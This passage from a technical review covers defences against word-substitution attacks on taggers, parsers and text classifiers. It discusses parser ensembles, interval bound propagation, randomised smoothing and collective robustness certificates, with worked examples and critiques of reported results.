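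Combining parsers helped only slightly. An attack on a RoBERTa parser succeeded on 46.1% of sentences. Adding a second parser with GloVe vectors lowered this to 43.8%, a third with ELMo to 42.5% and a fourth with ELECTRA to 41.5%. The share of correct heads on clean text rose from 97.09% to 97.25%, but running four parsers takes several times as much computation as running one. Averaging parsers that differ only in their random start also helped in almost all cases, though least with RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

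In Wang and colleagues' tests, retraining the RoBERTa parser reduced the success rate of their own attack by 16.6 points, and averaging reduced it by 4.6. They suggest that averaging should work better than adversarial training against new kinds of attack, because developers do not tune it to a particular one. That is plausible, but they did not test averaging against any other attack.

### What each defence requires

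The table compares the defences tested on sequence labellers and parsers. Its last column shows whether anyone repeated the attack with the protected model as its target, which is the least an attacker who knows about the defence would do.

| Defence | What the defender must know | Clean text, before and after | New attack on the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted word vectors (Yasunaga and colleagues) | Nothing about the attack | 97.54% to 97.58% | No text attack at all |
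| Generated sentences, tagger (Han and colleagues) | The attack, plus two reference taggers | 97.55% to 97.68% | None reported |
| Misspelt training text (Eger and Benz) | The kind of edit, for large gains | About 97% to 95.0–96.1% | No, random edits only |
| Rule-based recovery (Eger and colleagues) | That look-alikes are likely | Small loss | No, random edits only |
| Noise-aware training (Namysl and colleagues) | Roughly what errors to expect | No loss in entity recognition | No, noise only |
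| Adversarial sentences, RoBERTa parser (Wang and colleagues) | The attack | 97.09% to 97.03% | Not stated |
| Average of four parsers (Wang and colleagues) | Nothing about the attack | 97.09% to 97.25% | Not stated |

Noise-aware training is probably the best choice for scanned pages or hurried typing. The errors in such text do not change in response to the defence, so tests with random errors are a fair measure. The method also did not reduce accuracy on clean text.

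Eger and colleagues note that defences in computer vision proved less effective once researchers designed stronger attacks. Defences for taggers could fail in the same way, unless they come with a mathematical guarantee. For example, if a tagger is trained on shuffled letters, an attacker could switch to inserting symbols.

Han and colleagues could have tested their retrained tagger more strictly by training a new generator against it. This would have shown whether the defence made errors harder to find or only blocked the sentences the first generator tended to produce.

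## Mathematical guarantees against word substitution

A robustness certificate is a proof that no edit of a defined kind can change a model's output for a given input. It covers every edit of that kind, whereas a failed attack rules out only the edits it tried.

A method may fail to certify an output because a harmful edit exists or because the method is too crude to prove that none does. Researchers therefore report both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the model labels correctly and with a certificate. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the model's true robustness, since a better attack could only lower the measured accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower limit.

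### Listing the permitted edits

A proof of robustness must specify exactly which edits it covers. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allows each word up to eight substitutes with similar meanings, excluding those that make the text much less probable under a language model. The attacker may replace every word at once, so a typical film review in the paper's test data has about 10³¹ permitted versions.

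If the attacker may change only one word, a tester can run the tagger on every possible edited version of the sentence. A 24-word sentence with 20 substitutes per word has 480 such versions, and a tag that stays the same in all of them is certified against any single substitution from that list. Two substitutions allow 110,400 versions, three allow about 16 million, and replacing any number of the 24 words allows about 5 × 10³¹. The methods below are for cases with too many versions to try.

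### Interval bounds

Jia and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which carries the range of possible inputs through the network:

1. For each word, take the vectors of all its permitted substitutes and note the lowest and highest value of each number. These ranges form a box that contains every permitted vector.
2. At each weighted sum, find the highest possible result by using the top of the range where the weight is positive and the bottom where it is negative. Do the opposite for the lowest result.
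3. Where the network multiplies two numbers, as a recurrent network does, multiply the ends of their ranges in all four combinations and keep the smallest and largest products.
4. Certify the label if its lowest possible score is higher than the highest possible score of every other label.

The invented example below applies this to one tag. Suppose *heavy* has two permitted substitutes, its vector (a, b) affects the tag of *record*, and the verb score of *record* minus its noun score is 2a − b + 1.2.

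| Word in place of *heavy* | Vector | Verb score minus noun score |
|---|---|---|
| heavy | (1, 2) | 1.2 |
| severe | (1.5, 1) | 3.2 |
| large | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.7 |
| none (worst corner of the box) | (0.5, 2) | 0.2 |

The verb still scores higher at the worst corner, so the tag is certified. If the constant were 0.8 instead of 1.2, all three words would still give the correct tag, but the worst corner would score −0.2 and the proof would fail. This failure would be a false alarm, because no permitted word has that corner's vector.

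Such gaps grow from layer to layer. To keep the ranges narrow, Jia and colleagues train the network on a mixture of its ordinary loss and the highest loss that the ranges allow. The table shows the effect on a convolutional network that classifies film reviews as favourable or not.

| Training | Correct under attack, % | Certified, % |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| With randomly substituted copies | 35.2 | 0.3 |
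| On the interval bound | 75.0 | 74.2 |

The last model's true robust accuracy must be between 74.2% and 75.0%. The special training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. A recurrent network had a lower certified accuracy of 63.0%, probably because its long chain of calculations widens the ranges. The recurrent taggers described earlier would have the same problem.

In principle, interval bounds also work for a tagger with a CRF, though no one seems to have tried this. A verifier would give each tag in the tagger's original output its lowest possible word score and every other tag its highest, then run the Viterbi algorithm once. If the original sequence still scores highest, no permitted edit can change any tag, because the test gives every other sequence its greatest possible advantage wherever it differs from the original.

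In the earlier example, where *firm* replaces *company*, the worst scores for that word are 2 for noun and 2.5 for adjective. The wrong sequence A N V then scores 9.3, above the correct sequence's 8.6, so the proof correctly fails. If the adjective score of *firm* were 1.7, the wrong sequence would score 8.5, and all the tags would be certified.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does not require access to the network's internal calculations. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, apply it to text as follows:

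1. Give each word a set of up to 100 similar words.
2. Make many copies of the text, replacing each word with a random member of its set.
3. Run the model on every copy and output the label with the most votes.
4. Certify that label if its lead is too large for the permitted edits to overturn.

An edit changes the set of words used to make the random copies. Suppose an attacker replaces *clerk* with *judge*, and each word has a set of 100 words, 90 of which are in both sets. The edit affects at most 10% of the draws, so no label's share of the vote can rise or fall by more than 10 percentage points.

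If the attacker may change R words, the largest possible shift is

q = 1 − (product of the R smallest overlaps)

where each word's overlap is the share of its set that it has in common with the set of its least similar permitted substitute. The leading label can lose q and the runner-up can gain q, so the condition for a certificate is

leading share − runner-up share > 2q

Suppose the model gives 85% of its votes to one label and 12% to another, a lead of 0.73, and every overlap is 0.9. With one changed word, q is 0.1 and the lead must exceed 0.2. With four changed words, q is 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34 and the lead must exceed 0.69, so the certificate still holds. With five, the lead must exceed 0.82, so the certificate fails.

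The vote shares are estimated from a finite number of random copies, so the certificate holds only at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%. It also applies only to the voting system, and the underlying model may still be easy to fool when used without voting.

Ye and colleagues allowed the attacker to change every word. With a convolutional network, they certified 81.16% of film reviews, compared with 79.74% for Jia and colleagues' method on the same list of substitutes. On Amazon reviews, the figures were 24.92% and 14.00%. Ye and colleagues also certified 87.35% of the film reviews with BERT, which interval bounds could not handle. An ordinary BERT classifier scored 91% on unaltered reviews but 20.1% under attack.

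Jia and colleagues' method scored 74.2% in their own experiments and 79.74% in these. The two teams used different lists of substitutes, so certified accuracies from different papers are not directly comparable.

The size of the random sets also affects both accuracy and how many reviews can be certified. With up to 20 words per set, the convolutional network got 88.47% of the reviews right, but Ye and colleagues could certify only 65.58%. With up to 1,000, accuracy fell to 67.54%, and they could certify 65.13% of the reviews, nearly all of those the network got right. Their default of 100 gave the highest certified accuracy.

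### Certificates from 2024 to 2026

Recent work covers more kinds of edit and larger models. A substitution certificate is void as soon as an attacker inserts a single word, as Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED*. Their method deletes words at random instead of replacing them, and covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to a total of r edits. If p is the probability of deleting each word, r is

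log_p(1 − lead / 2), rounded down

With a lead of 0.9, the certificate covers five edits when p is 0.9 but none when p is 0.5, so the method needs very heavy deletion. Huang, Marchant and colleagues used deletion rates of 80% to 95%. The median certificate covered two edits for film reviews and eight for a satirical news detection dataset, whose articles average 385 words.

Deleting 90% of the words would probably work badly for tagging. A long article can still be recognisable as satire after that loss, but a 24-word sentence would keep only two or three words. A tagger given only *record* and *loss* has little evidence that *record* is a verb. If the program deletes *record* itself, the tagger has no token to tag.

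Smoothing also scales to larger models. The overview *NLP Verification* (2024) mentions tests on BERT and the language model Alpaca. *CluCERT* (2025) uses smoothing with substitutes of similar meaning to certify text classification by large language models, and *AdaptDel* (2025) makes the deletion rate adaptable.

Growth-bound methods instead limit how steeply a network's output can change. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, take the steepest possible slope of each output with respect to each input number. If M_ij is that limit and δ_j is the change in input number j, output i can change by at most

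Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|

Such a bound never understates the change in loss, whereas the gradient estimate did when *firm* replaced *company*. In a CRF, changing a word score changes the loss by at most the same amount. That swap changed two scores, by 2 and 2.5, so the bound gives a maximum rise of 4.5, more than four times the true rise of 1.05.

*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) adds a second term, for curvature, and claims that this gives tighter guarantees. But the first term alone already limits the change, and the second is never negative, so adding it cannot tighten the guarantee. Training a network to have less curvature may still make it more robust in practice.

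Both papers also present accuracy under attack as certified accuracy. *S-GBT* reports 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on a set of Yahoo questions, but its results table gives that figure as a convolutional network's accuracy under one attack. Bouri and Saoud also call their 84.3% certified, but it matches the table's figure for their method under the same attack. Both figures show only how well the models withstood a known attack.

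The 90.7% is also higher than the network's 63.3% accuracy on unaltered questions, because Bouri and colleagues attacked only questions that the network had answered correctly. As a share of all questions, it would be about 57%. The table lists 67.3% for the 2025 method. If that figure counts all questions, Bouri and colleagues' method did worse than the 2025 method, rather than 23.4 points better as the paper reports.

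### When every token has a label

All of these experiments concern one label for a whole text or pair of texts. A tagger labels every token, and a tester could certify each label separately. If eight of the ten tags in a sentence are certified against the same set of edits, no edit in the set can change any of those eight, because each proof covers every edit.

Counting the other two as lost can overstate the damage. Suppose that only *judge* in place of *clerk* can flip the ninth tag, and only *severe* in place of *heavy* can flip the tenth. An attacker limited to one substitution can flip either tag but not both, so at least nine tags will survive. In general,

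tags that survive the worst single edit ≥ tags that survive every edit

*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023; first appeared in 2021) was the first paper to use this difference in a certificate for many outputs. Its method relies on locality, which means that each output depends on only a small part of the input. For example, suppose that a tagger chooses each tag separately, using only the word itself and two words on either side, and that each of the 24 tags in a sentence could be flipped by some substitution. Certifying each tag separately would guarantee none of them, but a single substitution affects at most five tags, so at least 19 must stay the same.

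Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues list part-of-speech tagging as a task with many outputs, but they tested their method only on graphs, such as citation networks. On one citation network, the average number of changes their certificate could cover rose from 7 to 351. Without locality, their method gives the same result as separate certificates, so it would not help with a transformer tagger, in which every tag can depend on every word.

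Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, relax this requirement. For each output, they add little noise to the parts of the input that matter most and more noise elsewhere. They then calculate the most outputs an attacker with a limited budget could flip with one altered input. On a citation network, this gave better combinations of accuracy and robustness than uniform noise.

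The results were less clear for image segmentation, which labels every pixel. The method had to process 15 differently blurred sets of images, and most of its advantage over uniform smoothing disappeared when both used the same total number of images.

The team notes that transformers may in practice rely on a few tokens, which are not always nearby. That would make it harder to choose the noise for a tagger. In *The clerks who work in the old tax office record every loss*, a rule that added more noise to distant words could hide *clerks*, which the tagger needs in order to tag *record*.

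No one appears to have published a certificate tested on a part-of-speech tagger or a named entity recogniser. For a single substitution from a short list, a tester could still get an exact joint result for any tagger by running the tagger on all 480 edited sentences and recording the most tags that any one edit changes.

### Making many statistical claims at once

Smoothing a tagger would produce one statistical claim per token. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong claim in a 24-token sentence can be as high as 24%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of claims. Each claim can then have at most about a 0.04% chance of being wrong, which keeps the risk for the whole sentence at or below 1%.

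The stricter test needs more random copies, but the same copies work for every tag. If a tag is the same in every copy, showing that its true vote share is above 90% takes 44 copies at the 1% level and 74 at the 0.04% level. Closer votes need many more. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) treats the simple correction as too demanding for images with very many pixels and uses more efficient ones.

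The model also abstains on pixels whose leading label has too small a share of the vote, so one unstable pixel does not spoil the result for the whole image. This method certified the correct label for up to 88% of pixels in a collection of street scenes. A tagger could similarly abstain on difficult words such as *that* and keep its certificates for the rest of the sentence.

Treating the whole tag sequence as one label would need no correction, but few sentences would have one sequence that was clearly the most common. If each of 24 tags independently matched the usual output in 97% of copies, the full sequence would match in only 48% (0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.48).

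### A guaranteed tag can be wrong

A guarantee that a tag will not change is useful only if every permitted substitute leaves the true tag unchanged. The substitution lists used for text classification were not designed to preserve tags. For example, Jia and colleagues give *better* as a substitute for *best*. When both are adjectives, the universal tag stays the same, but the Penn tag changes from superlative to comparative. A guarantee that the tagger's Penn tag stays the same would therefore prove that it mislabels the word in at least one of the two sentences.

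The same problem can affect words that the attacker does not edit. Replacing *fed* with *let* in *He fed her duck* changes *duck* from a noun to a verb, so a tagger certified to give *duck* the same tag under that edit must be wrong in one of the two sentences.

Certificates against arbitrary substitutions conflict even more with correct tagging. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proved that, for some film reviews, replacing any one word with any other could not change a classifier's output. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) also allows any word as a substitute. Such guarantees make sense for the overall opinion of a review. But a tagger with the same guarantee for the edited word's own tag would have to give *heavy* and *bank* the same tag in *the heavy loss*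 and *the bank loss*.

Smoothing has a related weakness, even when the permitted list is sound. Ye and colleagues build their random sets by following chains of synonyms, so a set can contain words that are not on the permitted list, some of which may belong to another word class. If most of the random substitutes for an adjective were nouns, the majority vote would give the adjective the wrong tag even if the tagger labelled every copy of the sentence correctly.

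A sound list of substitutes for tagging would have to depend on the sentence, and the ways of checking them described earlier have the same drawbacks here. La Malfa and colleagues, for example, used an automatic part-of-speech tagger as a filter when searching for harmful edits, but a certificate built on such a filter would be only as reliable as the tagger. Bouri and Saoud note that real attackers need not keep to the defender's list, and a certificate gives no protection against words outside it.
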